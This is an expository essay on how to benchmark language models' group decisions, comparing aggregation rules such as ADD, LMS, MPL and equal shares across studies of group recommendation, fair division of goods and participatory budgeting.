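2. Otherwise, write down the list of rules before running any model, with a reason why a group might want each one. Specify thresholds and how to handle ties. Leave out duplicates and any rule that can pick a Pareto-dominated option as its only winner.
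3. Compute every rule's winners for every profile, and remove dominated options from tied winners. Report how often each pair of rules agrees and how often a random pick would match each rule.
4. Test rule execution separately by naming each rule in the prompt, and repeat some of the open prompts to see how often the answers change by themselves.
5. For profiles on which all the rules pick the same option, report plain accuracy. For all profiles, report how often the model recommends a dominated option.
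6. For conflict cases, report the share of answers that match each rule, the share that match none and the share that ask the user or decline to choose. Add the average loss under each rule in that rule's units, and don't add the losses together.
7. Say that one model is better than another only if it does at least as well under every rule and clearly better under at least one, with enough profiles to rule out a meaningful disadvantage. If the order depends on the rule, name the rule in the claim, as in "Gemma matches MPL better than Llama does".
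8. Publish the profiles, the prompts and the models' full answers so that others can score them against rules that weren't on the list.

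## Whether human judgement can say which rule fits

A researcher with no reason to prefer one rule could ask people for their judgements and score models against them. Several studies have collected such judgements. People agree fairly well on some recommendations that a group shouldn't get, but not on a rule that suits every group.

### Choosing for John, Adam and Mary

Masthoff gave her ten-item table to 39 final-year computing students and asked what the three viewers should watch if they had time for one clip, two clips, and so on up to seven. For one clip, 36 students chose F, two chose E and one accepted either. Nobody chose A, even though John and Mary both gave it a 10.

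F loses under plurality and MPL, so neither rule describes what these students thought best. But F wins or ties for first under both ADD and LMS, so the first choice can't distinguish those two. The longer lists hardly help, because ADD, LMS and the compromise that averages ratings after removing anything someone strongly dislikes all allow F, E, H, D and J as the first five clips. The sixth is A under ADD, G under LMS and B under the compromise with a minimum rating of 4. Seven students followed ADD throughout, five LMS and five the compromise. Six more matched LMS until their last pick or so.

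Ten students also broke the Pareto condition in their lists. Eight of them put G, rated 6, 6 and 5, ahead of D, rated 6, 9 and 7. Two explained that they had looked at how far apart the ratings were, which favours a clip that everyone finds equally mediocre. An answer key built from one of those eight lists would mark a model wrong for preferring D, even though no viewer likes D less than G. To correct the key, the researcher would have to overrule the student with a condition like those that theorists use.

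Masthoff told 21 of the students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather, expecting them to give his tastes more weight. She found no significant difference, and one student reported partly ignoring Adam's scores because of his age. People's judgements can therefore depend on facts about the group that aren't in its ratings, and not always in the direction a researcher expects.

### Judging finished lists

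In a second experiment, Masthoff showed 22 academics the lists that different rules produce from the same table. Each participant took John's place, with Adam and Mary as two friends, and rated how satisfied each viewer would be, from 1 to 7. Each list received seven or eight sets of ratings.

The results conflicted with those of the first experiment. Masthoff dropped LMS from further consideration because of how participants judged its list, although 11 students had followed that rule completely or almost completely. No student had followed MPL, but participants thought that, on average, its list would leave nobody dissatisfied.

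This is partly because four of the lists share five clips (D, E, F, H and J) and differ only in the sixth clip and slightly in order.

| Rule | Sixth clip | John, Adam and Mary's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | A | 10, 1, 10 |
| Multiplied ratings | I | 10, 3, 7 |
| ADD without clips rated below 4 | B | 4, 9, 5 |
| LMS | G | 6, 6, 5 |

Participants therefore judged LMS poorly largely because of one dull clip. The list made by multiplying ratings did best. It was the only list for which every participant gave every viewer a score of at least 4, and each viewer's average score was above 5.

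Almost all participants talked about whether the list included a viewer's favourites, and many marked the LMS list down for leaving out A. Someone choosing six clips can include one that Adam hates and make up for it with five he likes, which isn't possible when choosing a single clip. Participants were also viewing John's ratings as their own, which may have made the absence of A seem worse.

A researcher who tests single recommendations should therefore give more weight to the first experiment. The second is more relevant to playlists or to a group that meets every week.

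The second experiment also produced evidence about whether rating points are equally spaced. If they are, the list made by multiplying ratings gives John 93% of the best total he could get from six clips and Mary 91% of hers. If steps near the ends of the scale count for more, as in the conversion to −25, −16 and so on described earlier, John gets 78% (85 of a possible 109 points) and Mary gets 59% (35 of 59). Participants thought John would be clearly more satisfied than Mary, which fits the second calculation better.

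E has the higher sum after the conversion, but nearly all the students chose F, which makes their choice harder to explain as simple addition. They may have wanted to protect the least satisfied viewer, or they may have added the printed numbers and broken the tie in favour of F. The experiments can't show which explanation is right because they used different participants and tasks.

### What real groups chose

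Members of real groups can argue with one another, unlike imaginary viewers. In *Observing group decision making processes*, Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues (2016) studied 78 people in 24 real groups of two to four. Each participant first rated ten European cities from 1 to 5. Each group then met, discussed the cities and agreed on one to visit, and on a second choice in case the first became unavailable.

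The researchers checked how well each rule predicted the group's first choice:

| Rule | Precision for the first choice |
|---|---|
| Multiplied ratings | 0.343 |
| ADD | 0.333 |
| Median rating | 0.277 |
| LMS | 0.200 |
| MPL | 0.140 |

Picking one of the ten cities at random would score 0.10, so MPL did barely better than chance. With only 24 groups, the gap between multiplied ratings and ADD amounts to about a quarter of one group, and even the gap between ADD and LMS is uncertain. The main result is that every rule missed at least about two-thirds of the choices.

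The groups may have had good reasons to depart from the rules. Forty people didn't get the city they had rated highest, but 27 of them still said they were excited about the group's choice. Of the 38 who got their favourite, 35 were excited. Delic and colleagues conclude that a group forms its preferences partly during the discussion. If so, a model given only the earlier ratings lacks information that the group used. Some people may also have persuaded themselves to like a decision they could no longer change.

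A later analysis, *Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender Systems*, used an expanded version of this study with 200 people in 60 groups. It compared three rules on four measures of how well they predicted the groups' behaviour. Lower scores are better on the first two measures, and higher scores are better on the last two.

| Rule | Typical error | Error for the worst-predicted group | NDCG for the top five | Mean average precision |
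|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD (as an average) | 1.041 | 1.814 | 0.676 | 0.218 |
| LMS | 0.919 | 2.170 | 0.682 | 0.209 |
| MPL | 1.766 | 2.518 | 0.682 | 0.218 |

Each rule comes first or ties for first on two of the four measures. LMS has the lowest typical error, but ADD has a lower error on the group that is hardest to predict. MPL has by far the largest errors on both of these measures, yet it ties for first on the two ranking measures. This is probably because a group's highest rating for a city is usually higher than the whole group's liking for it. Overestimates like this raise the error but don't affect the ranking measures if the cities are still in the right order.

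A researcher who wanted to use these groups to find the correct rule would therefore have to choose an error measure first, and that choice would largely determine the answer. According to the analysis, groups behave differently from one another, and no single rule describes them all. Even a rule that predicted every choice would only describe how groups decide, which may include giving in to the person who argues longest.

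### Six rules and four kinds of group

Another approach is to show people a recommendation and ask whether it is good. Barile, Najafian and colleagues did this with 399 online participants in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations* (2021). They showed participants four friends' ratings of three restaurants, on a scale of 1 to 5, and a recommendation from one of five rules.

| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Lowest |
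|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Participants rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the recommendation was fair to all members, that the members would agree on it and that they would be satisfied with it. They rated MPL lower than every other rule on all three, and APP and MAJ as less fair than LMS.

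The five rules recommend only three different restaurants, so the study compared the restaurants more than it compared the rules. LMS picks A and MPL picks C. ADD and APP (with a threshold of 3) pick B, as does MAJ unless the tie between A's two 2s and two 4s counts as a 4. Participants objected to C, which three of the four friends had given the lowest possible rating. Some also thought it fairer to choose A, which two people rated 2, than B, which one person rated 1, although B has the higher total. Participants' ratings of A and B did not differ significantly on satisfaction or agreement.

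Some participants also read an explanation of the rule, which made no detectable difference. ADD recommended the same restaurant as APP, so it is probably chance that participants rated only APP significantly less fair than LMS.

In 2023, Barile and colleagues republished this study alongside a larger one in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*. They noted that Tran and colleagues had earlier used the same restaurants and ratings but found LMS worse than ADD, APP and MAJ. In that experiment, each participant saw several rules and answered questions about the explanations. The same ratings can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about LMS when researchers change the procedure.

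In the second study, each of 288 participants judged one of six rules on four imaginary groups, one for each group configuration. Each group consisted of five friends who had rated ten restaurants. For all three questions, the best rule depended on the configuration.

| Group configuration | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Uniform (similar tastes) | FAI and MPL did best |
| Coalitional (two camps) | FAI and MAJ did best, followed by LMS |
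| Divergent (different tastes) | ADD did best, and beat every other rule on satisfaction |
| Minority (one dissenter) | MPL did worst; ADD looked best, but not significantly |

The MPL results make sense, because an item that one person loves is a safer choice when tastes are similar than when one member dissents. The first study's restaurants were also a minority case, since Alex disagreed with the other three, which may be why MPL did so badly there.

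At one point the paper calls the interaction between rules and configurations an interaction between rules and explanations. This appears to be a slip, since the same passage reports that rules and explanations did not interact, and the follow-up tests compare the rules within each configuration.

A more serious problem is that participants never judged a rule's first choice. In the scenario, the friends had already visited the rule's top three restaurants and wouldn't repeat them, so the recommendation was its fourth choice. Barile and colleagues did this partly to include FAI, which only makes sense over several rounds.

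Masthoff's table shows how much this could matter. MPL's top three clips are A, E and I, and B, D, F and H tie for fourth. If the tie-break picks F, participants would judge MPL by the clip that wins under LMS. LMS would already have used F and E, so they would judge it by something like J. Participants could then rate MPL above LMS even if they cared only about the least satisfied viewer.

Participants can also consider the earlier visits. Someone who sees that one camp has got its choice three times may think it fair for the other camp to choose next, whatever the ratings of the fourth restaurant. Barile and colleagues suggest that this kind of balance helps explain the results for coalitional groups. We can't assume that people would have the same preferences in a benchmark that asks for one recommendation with no history.

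The participants were outsiders who weren't going to eat at any of the restaurants. Barile and colleagues expect that group members would judge differently, especially those the recommendation served poorly. Each configuration also had only one table of ratings, so each rule's result for divergent groups, for example, rests on one restaurant.

### Training a model on the verdicts

If the best rule depends on the group, a system could choose a rule for each group by predicting how people would judge the results. Waterschoot and colleagues built one in July 2026 using the 1,152 assessments from the 288 participants. They set aside 262 for testing. For the other 890, they had a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write short justifications for the participants' scores, often several for the same score. They then trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, on the resulting 5,318 examples.

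The evaluation compared the distribution of each model's scores with the distribution of human scores on 1,180 new scenarios. The distance between the two is the average number of scale points the model's scores would have to move to match the human distribution. For the fairness scores, this distance was 1.57 for the untrained Llama model, which gave nearly everything a high score, and 0.70 for the trained OLMo model.

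This comparison can't show that the model judges any particular group as people would. A program that assigned the human scores in random order would have a distance close to zero, even though its scores had nothing to do with the recommendations. Waterschoot and colleagues also used the trained model to make choices, and those results are a better test.

For each of 16 new groups, they computed all six rules' recommendations. The OLMo model scored each recommendation five times on fairness, satisfaction and consensus, and the system chose the one with the highest average. It chose ADD's recommendation for six groups, FAI's for four, LMS's and MPL's for two each, and APP's and MAJ's for one each. It chose MPL's only for uniform groups, and for minority groups it chose only ADD's or FAI's, much as one would expect from the earlier human results.

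Then 284 new participants each judged four groups, seeing only the recommendations from one rule or only those the system had chosen. These are the average scores, on the scale from −3 to 3:

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| FAI | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ADD | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| LMS | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| APP | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
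| MAJ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| MPL | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The system had the highest average scores for fairness and consensus and came second to FAI on satisfaction. These figures don't match the paper's abstract, which ranks the system first on satisfaction and consensus.

After a correction for testing three questions, the methods differed significantly overall only on consensus. The interaction between method and group configuration was significant for all three questions. For example, the system beat both ADD and APP on fairness and consensus in coalitional groups, and beat MAJ and MPL on satisfaction in minority groups.

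Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant advantage for the system over FAI, the rule that lets people take turns. The system's lead on fairness is 0.21, but with about 40 people per method, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.18. The experiment supports adapting the rule to the group over always using MPL or MAJ, but it doesn't show that adapting is better than always using FAI.

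The ranking of the rules also changed between the two studies. In 2023, MAJ was among the best rules for coalitional groups and significantly more satisfying overall than MPL, but in 2026 it was almost level with MPL at the bottom. The 2026 study used the same format and questions with new groups. FAI and ADD did well both times, so the evidence for them is stronger.

Individual verdicts also varied widely. The standard deviations in the 2026 study ranged from 1.47 to 1.79, much larger than most differences between the rules. With a standard deviation of 1.7, a researcher would need about 580 ratings of each option to estimate the difference between two options with a standard error of 0.1. A benchmark of 1,000 profiles with two plausible answers each would therefore need more than a million ratings. With only a handful of raters per profile, the answer key would depend heavily on who the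 raters were.

### Averaging the raters

Someone still has to choose how to combine human ratings, however many there are. The system in the 2026 study averages over five simulated assessments and three questions, which is ADD applied to raters and questions instead of group members. One could object that using human judgement then only moves the choice of rule from combining members' preferences to combining ratings.

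An invented example shows that the objection can matter. Suppose 100 people rate the two defensible options in Du's printed profile, C and D. The two users in the profile give C ratings of 1 and 9, and both give D a 4. Sixty of the 100 people care mainly about the total rating, and forty care mainly about the worse-off user.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 60 raters | +1 | 0 |
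| Score from each of the 40 raters | −2 | +2 |
| Average | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Median | +1 | 0 |

The average favours D because the minority feels more strongly, but the median favours C, as would a majority vote among the raters. Masthoff singled out multiplied ratings by another method. She looked for a list that no participant had scored low for any viewer, which resembles applying LMS to the verdicts.

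The objection matters little when people mostly agree. With 36 of 39 students choosing F, any sensible way of combining their answers gives F. A researcher can check this for each profile by combining the verdicts in several ways and keeping only the profiles where the result stays the same. The conflict cases that make people disagree would probably drop out, so the remaining key would be reliable but contain fewer of the hard choices.

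The objection is also weaker when the raters are estimating a fact. "The members will be satisfied" is a prediction that a researcher could check by asking the members, so averaging outsiders' guesses is a reasonable way to reduce error, as it is for judges trying to find the truth. But if the raters are judging whether "the recommendation is fair to all", and some think fairness means the highest total while others think it means protecting the worst-off member, their average is a compromise between two moral views and not a better estimate of either.

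Neither Barile and colleagues nor Waterschoot and colleagues had real group members to check the predictions against. The travel groups give some reason to want that check, since most people who didn't get their favourite city were still excited about the one they got. An outsider who saw only the ratings would probably not have expected this.

Asking the group's members instead of outsiders doesn't remove the problem either. If John, Adam and Mary each say how satisfied they would be with every option, the result is another preference profile, and the researcher still has to choose between its sum and its minimum.

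### Choosing the rule with the most repeatable results

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to choose a rule without asking anyone to judge. They pick the rule whose results would change least if one collected the preferences again from similar people. Since there is usually only one set of preferences, they split it to simulate collecting them again.

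1. List the rules that would be acceptable.
2. Assign each voter at random to one of two groups.
3. Apply each rule to both groups separately and measure how much its two rankings disagree.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

The disagreement between two rankings is one point for each pair of options they put in opposite orders, and half a point for each pair that either ranking ties. The half point stops a rule from looking consistent just because it ties all the options.

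Their example compares plurality with antiplurality, which counts only last places. A small version has six voters. Two rank three options X-Y-Z, two rank them X-Z-Y and two rank them Y-Z-X. Here are two of the possible splits:

| Split | Disagreement under plurality | Disagreement under antiplurality |
|---|---|---|
| One voter of each kind on each side | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both X-Y-Z voters and one X-Z-Y voter against the other three | 1.5 | 3 |

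In the first split, plurality gives X-Y-Z on both sides, while antiplurality ties all three options because each has one last place. In the second, antiplurality's two rankings are opposites. Over all random splits, plurality averages at most about 1.3 and antiplurality at least 1.5, so the method picks plurality. This seems sensible, because the options here differ in their number of first places but not last places.

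The method works well when people are trying to judge the same thing. When Berker and colleagues generated rankings from two standard noise models, each model's maximum likelihood rule was also the most consistent. They also applied the method to reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Averaging the scores gave the lowest disagreement, 0.364 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Using only the highest score gave 0.409, and only the lowest gave 0.444.

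The telescope scores don't show that ADD is better than LMS for a household. Different reviewers could have scored the same proposals, so a rule that depends on one harsh reviewer makes the outcome partly a matter of luck, whereas John, Adam and Mary are the entire group. If John and Mary are put on one side and Adam on the other, both ADD and LMS rank A first on one side and last on the other. That disagreement measures how much their tastes differ, and more data would not reduce it. Penalising LMS for responding to one person's ratings would also assume that it shouldn't, which its supporters deny.

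Consistency alone isn't enough, because a rule that always picks the first option on the list would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring candidate rules to treat all voters and all options alike, so the result still depends on which rules someone considers acceptable. It can also depend on how disagreement is measured.

The method can also rank an option lower after a voter moves it up, because the new vote may change which rule is most consistent. Berker and colleagues found this to be rare in practice. They also proved that no method that treats voters alike can always avoid it while meeting another of their conditions, that reversing everyone's ranking should also reverse the chosen rule.

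The method is more promising for combining the verdicts of outside raters, because those raters are a sample. A researcher could split the 284 participants in the 2026 study many times and see which summary, such as the mean or the median, ranked the recommendations most consistently. This would deal with the noise in their verdicts, but it wouldn't show whether the raters who care about totals are right about fairness.

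### Asking the group

The group's members have the best claim to choose the rule. If they agree on one in advance, its result is right in the procedural sense described earlier, whatever outsiders think. A model can also return the choice to them, as Du's models did when the prompt reserved that choice for the users.

Members who already know the ratings can see what each rule would give them, so asking them to vote on the rule would be much the same as asking them to vote on the clip. In Masthoff's table, Mary does best under plurality, which picks A, and Adam does best under LMS, which picks F. Berker and colleagues cite research showing that voters often prefer the rules that help their favourite candidate. If the three viewers disagree about the rule, they need another rule to settle the disagreement.

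It would help to ask the group for a rule before anyone has seen the options, or for one that will apply to many evenings. Mary might insist on plurality tonight, but she would have less reason to want it for a whole year if she didn't know how often she would be in the minority. A test can imitate this by stating in the prompt what the group agreed, such as "we take turns" or "nobody should have to watch something they hate". Taking turns settles the procedure if the prompt also says whose turn it is. Ruling out anything someone hates removes A but leaves E and F, so even a clear answer from the group may leave more than one option in the key.

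## The same problem in dividing goods and public budgets

In group recommendation, everyone gets the same film or restaurant. When a model divides an inheritance or spends a city's money, people can get different things, so there are more possible answers and more criteria for judging them.

### Four criteria and three goods

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods. Each person's values for the goods add up to 100.

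| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods, and a good can be left out. The study uses four fairness and welfare criteria:

- Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own.
- Equitability: the gap in value between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible.
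- Maximin: the worst-off person gets as much value as possible.
- Total welfare: the sum of everyone's values is as high as possible.

Maximin works like LMS and total welfare works like ADD. Envy-freeness has no real counterpart in group recommendation, because people who all watch the same film can't envy each other's share. In the example, each criterion leads to a different division:

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Criterion met |
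|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | Equitability |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | Total welfare |

The first two divisions each waste a good, and the third dominates both. No division that hands out all three goods is envy-free. Giving nobody anything is both envy-free and perfectly equal, so neither criterion is a sensible answer key by itself.

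Envy-freeness has the advantage of never comparing one person's values with another's. Suppose all of the second person's values double. The first division is still envy-free. But the last division is now worth 80 to each person, so it satisfies both maximin and equitability, while maximizing total welfare means giving everything to the second person.

### What models and people chose

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, who had asked people for the fairest division. Each problem had two or three people and three to six goods, and three problems also had money to divide. Four models from 2024 answered each problem 100 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each criterion and the percentage that were not Pareto-dominated.

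| | Total welfare | Envy-freeness | Maximin | Equitability | Not dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 8.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 7.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 39.7 |
| People | 12.4 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 45.8 |

Scoring only total welfare puts Llama first and people last. Scoring maximin or equitability instead swaps the two, and Claude ranks first on envy-freeness.

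The columns can't be compared because some criteria are much easier to meet by chance. In one problem, 28 divisions are envy-free but only one is perfectly equitable. So people's higher score for envy-freeness than for equitability doesn't show that they care more about avoiding envy.

One of the problems, with three people and four goods, shows what lies behind these averages:

| Values for the three people | Criteria met | Share of people | Most common answer from |
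|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equitability | 32.6% | No model |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-freeness and maximin | 28.1% | Claude (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-freeness | 18.4% | Gemini (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | Total welfare | 7.9% | Llama (69%) |

A total-welfare key would mark Claude's and GPT-4o's usual answer wrong because that answer totals 160 instead of 165, although it gives the worst-off person 48 instead of 20. A key based on people's most common answer would mark all four models' usual answers wrong, and its correct answer would be worse for all three people than the division in the second row. Some of Masthoff's students made a similar choice when they preferred a clip with even ratings to one that everyone liked at least as much.

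### Finding an equal division

When a model doesn't return the equal division, it may be applying a different criterion, or it may have failed to find that division. If each of four goods can go to any of three people or to nobody, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible divisions to search, compared with Du's five options.

Hosseini and Khanna tested this by letting the models choose from a short menu of divisions. In the problem above, GPT-4o had produced the equal division once in 100 answers and Claude never had. With the menu, both chose it more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose equal divisions.

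The models also struggled to find an equal division when the prompt explicitly asked for one. Across four problems, GPT-4o succeeded in 3% to 37% of its answers, and no other model exceeded 12% on any problem. When asked for the highest total instead, Claude found it in at least 85% of its answers. The models' explanations described giving goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which often produces a high total but rarely an equal division. Their low equitability scores therefore partly reflect difficulty carrying out the rule, and are weak evidence of which rule they would choose.

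Requiring a structured answer straight away also changed the most common division in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, avoided the search problem by showing models a share they had supposedly received and asking them to judge it. The items, values and questions came from an earlier experiment with 150 people. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the corresponding person's answer 61% of the time, and the other six models in the main comparison did so 55% to 67% of the time.

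Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another. Han and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases with and without human consensus. The same reasoning supports separating agreement cases from conflict cases when scoring group recommendations.

The written reasoning of three models also showed that the wording of the question largely determined the criterion. When the prompt asked whether a share was acceptable and hid how the other items were divided, the models mostly checked whether the share was worth at least a quarter of the total, since there were four people. When the prompt asked whether they wanted to swap, the models mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A researcher may therefore think a prompt leaves the criterion open when its wording strongly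 suggests one.

### Greedy and proportional budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on public projects and the city funds some of them within a spending limit. Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend, and every project costs $20,000. Sixty residents approve all five projects in the north of the city, and forty approve all five in the south.

A greedy welfare rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, so it funds all five northern ones. A proportional rule gives each large enough group influence in proportion to its size. The method of equal shares does this by giving each resident an equal part of the budget, here $1,000, which they can spend only on projects they support. The northern residents can then afford three projects and the southern residents two.

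| Rule | Projects funded | Approved projects, summed over residents | Southern residents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 northern | 5 × 60 = 300 | Nothing they approved |
| Equal shares | 3 northern, 2 southern | 3 × 60 + 2 × 40 = 260 | 2 projects each |

Even the greedy rule's result depends on how one measures satisfaction. Suppose the budget can cover either one $50,000 project that 60 people approve or two $25,000 projects that 40 people each approve. Counting approvals equally favours the two smaller projects, by 80 to 60. Weighting each approval by the project's cost favours the large one, by $3 million to $2 million.

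### Rules written by a language model

Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used GPT-4o mini to write new rules for choosing projects instead of having it choose the projects directly. A program asked the model for rules written as code, tested them on real budgets, kept the best ones and asked for variations. It scored each rule by its total welfare, as a share of the highest possible, and subtracted a full point on any budget where proportionality fell below a threshold. The threshold works much like the minimum rating in MusicFX.

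To measure proportionality, the researchers listed every set of projects that a group of residents had all approved and could afford with their share of the budget. For each set, they found the group member who did worst under the rule and calculated what fraction of the set's satisfaction that person received, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the average of these fractions.

In the invented city, the northern residents can afford 25 sets of one to three projects, and the southern residents can afford 15 sets of one or two. The greedy rule scores 1 on the northern sets and 0 on the southern ones, for an average of 25/40, or 0.625. Equal shares scores 1, but achieves only 87% of the maximum welfare.

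The study used 617 real budgets from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The next table gives results for the 225 budgets that had approval ballots and at least 1,000 voters. The program had not used any of these 225 to develop its rules. Each cell shows welfare first and proportionality second.

| Rule | Satisfaction measured by money spent | Satisfaction measured by number of projects |
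|---|---|---|
| Highest possible welfare | 1.000, 0.536 | 1.000, 0.926 |
| Greedy | 0.971, 0.686 | 0.984, 0.967 |
| Sequential Phragmén (proportional) | 0.695, 0.956 | 0.959, 0.960 |
| Equal shares | 0.470, 0.806 | 0.719, 0.834 |
| Equal shares, with leftover money spent greedily | 0.797, 0.927 | 0.984, 0.964 |
| Written by the model | 0.814, 0.901 | 0.986, 0.941 |

When satisfaction is measured by money spent, a researcher who looked only at welfare would recommend the greedy rule and miss how poorly it serves some groups. When satisfaction is measured by the number of projects funded, the greedy rule has the highest proportionality score in the table and loses less than 2% of the possible welfare, probably because it then favours cheap projects, which leaves money for more groups. The conflict between welfare and proportionality therefore depends heavily on what residents are assumed to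 value, which can't be learned from their approval ballots.

Thach and colleagues conclude that the model's rules generally achieve higher welfare than existing proportional rules, with similar fairness. When satisfaction is measured by money, this is clearly true for the 133 smaller test budgets, where the model's rules beat the completed version of equal shares on both welfare and proportionality. On the larger budgets, they scored 0.017 higher on welfare but 0.026 lower on proportionality.

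A high average also doesn't guarantee proportional treatment in any particular city. One of the model's rules funds projects in order of this score:

√(share of residents who approve) / (1 + cost/budget)

All ten projects in the invented city cost the same, so this rule ranks them by approval and funds only the northern ones, as the greedy rule does. It can't do otherwise because its formula ignores which residents approve which projects.

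### Models as voters

An earlier study, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), used models in place of the residents. It compared the votes of 180 students in Zurich with 180 simulated votes each from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. The ballots covered 24 projects and came in four kinds: approve any number of projects, choose exactly five, distribute ten points, or rank the top five.

The researchers ranked the projects by total votes or points and compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across the four ballots, the average τ was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2. The ballot format therefore had little effect on the students' collective ranking but a much larger effect on Llama 2's.

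GPT-4's ranking agreed with the students' only moderately, with a τ of 0.39. If there are no ties, the two rankings put about 70% of pairs of projects in the same order. Adding descriptions based on each student's stated interests raised τ to 0.54. For Llama 2, the same change raised it from −0.04 to 0.12. Replacing the students with GPT-4 changed the result much more than giving the students a different ballot did.

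That comparison covers only ways of collecting votes and converting them to points. Yang and colleagues did not compare greedy and proportional counting, which could have funded different projects from the same ballots, so their results can't show whether the agreement between models and people depends on the counting rule.

### Budgets with a rule set in advance

A city usually sets its aggregation rule before residents vote, whereas friends choosing a restaurant rarely agree on one first. If a model's task is to work out which projects won, the city's rule determines the correct answer.

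A prompt can also specify the criterion. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, told three open models to maximise total approvals within a budget. They scored the models' choices as a fraction of the welfare achieved by a greedy rule that ranks projects by approvals per dollar. Each of the 24 budgets had 10 or 20 projects and about 75 voters.

Qwen 2.5 scored 0.59 when prompted to follow the greedy rule step by step, and 0.90 when given the task as an optimisation problem. Damle and Faltings found that models following the greedy instructions often skipped projects or stopped early. In one case, Llama 3.1 spent only $137,000 of $500,000. Scoring these failures against a welfare key is appropriate because the prompt had already specified what to maximise.

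The scores are less informative about whether the models took voters' preferences into account. Across all models and prompts, they averaged 0.67 with the votes included and 0.68 when information such as voters' age and education replaced the votes. Damle and Faltings take the similar scores as a sign that models can infer preferences. But a model could also score fairly well by choosing many cheap projects, whatever the voters preferred, so the test needs a baseline that uses no information about the voters.

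Even with an agreed goal, the greedy result isn't always the best one. Suppose the budget is $10,000. One project costs $6,000 and has 60 approvals, and two others cost $5,000 and have 45 each. The greedy rule funds the first project, which has the most approvals per dollar, and leaves too little money for either of the others. Funding the other two would give 90 approvals instead of 60. The first project is the right answer if the prompt specifies the greedy rule, but the answer key should list the other two if the prompt specifies maximising approvals. A computer can find the maximum for 20 projects by checking about a million combinations.
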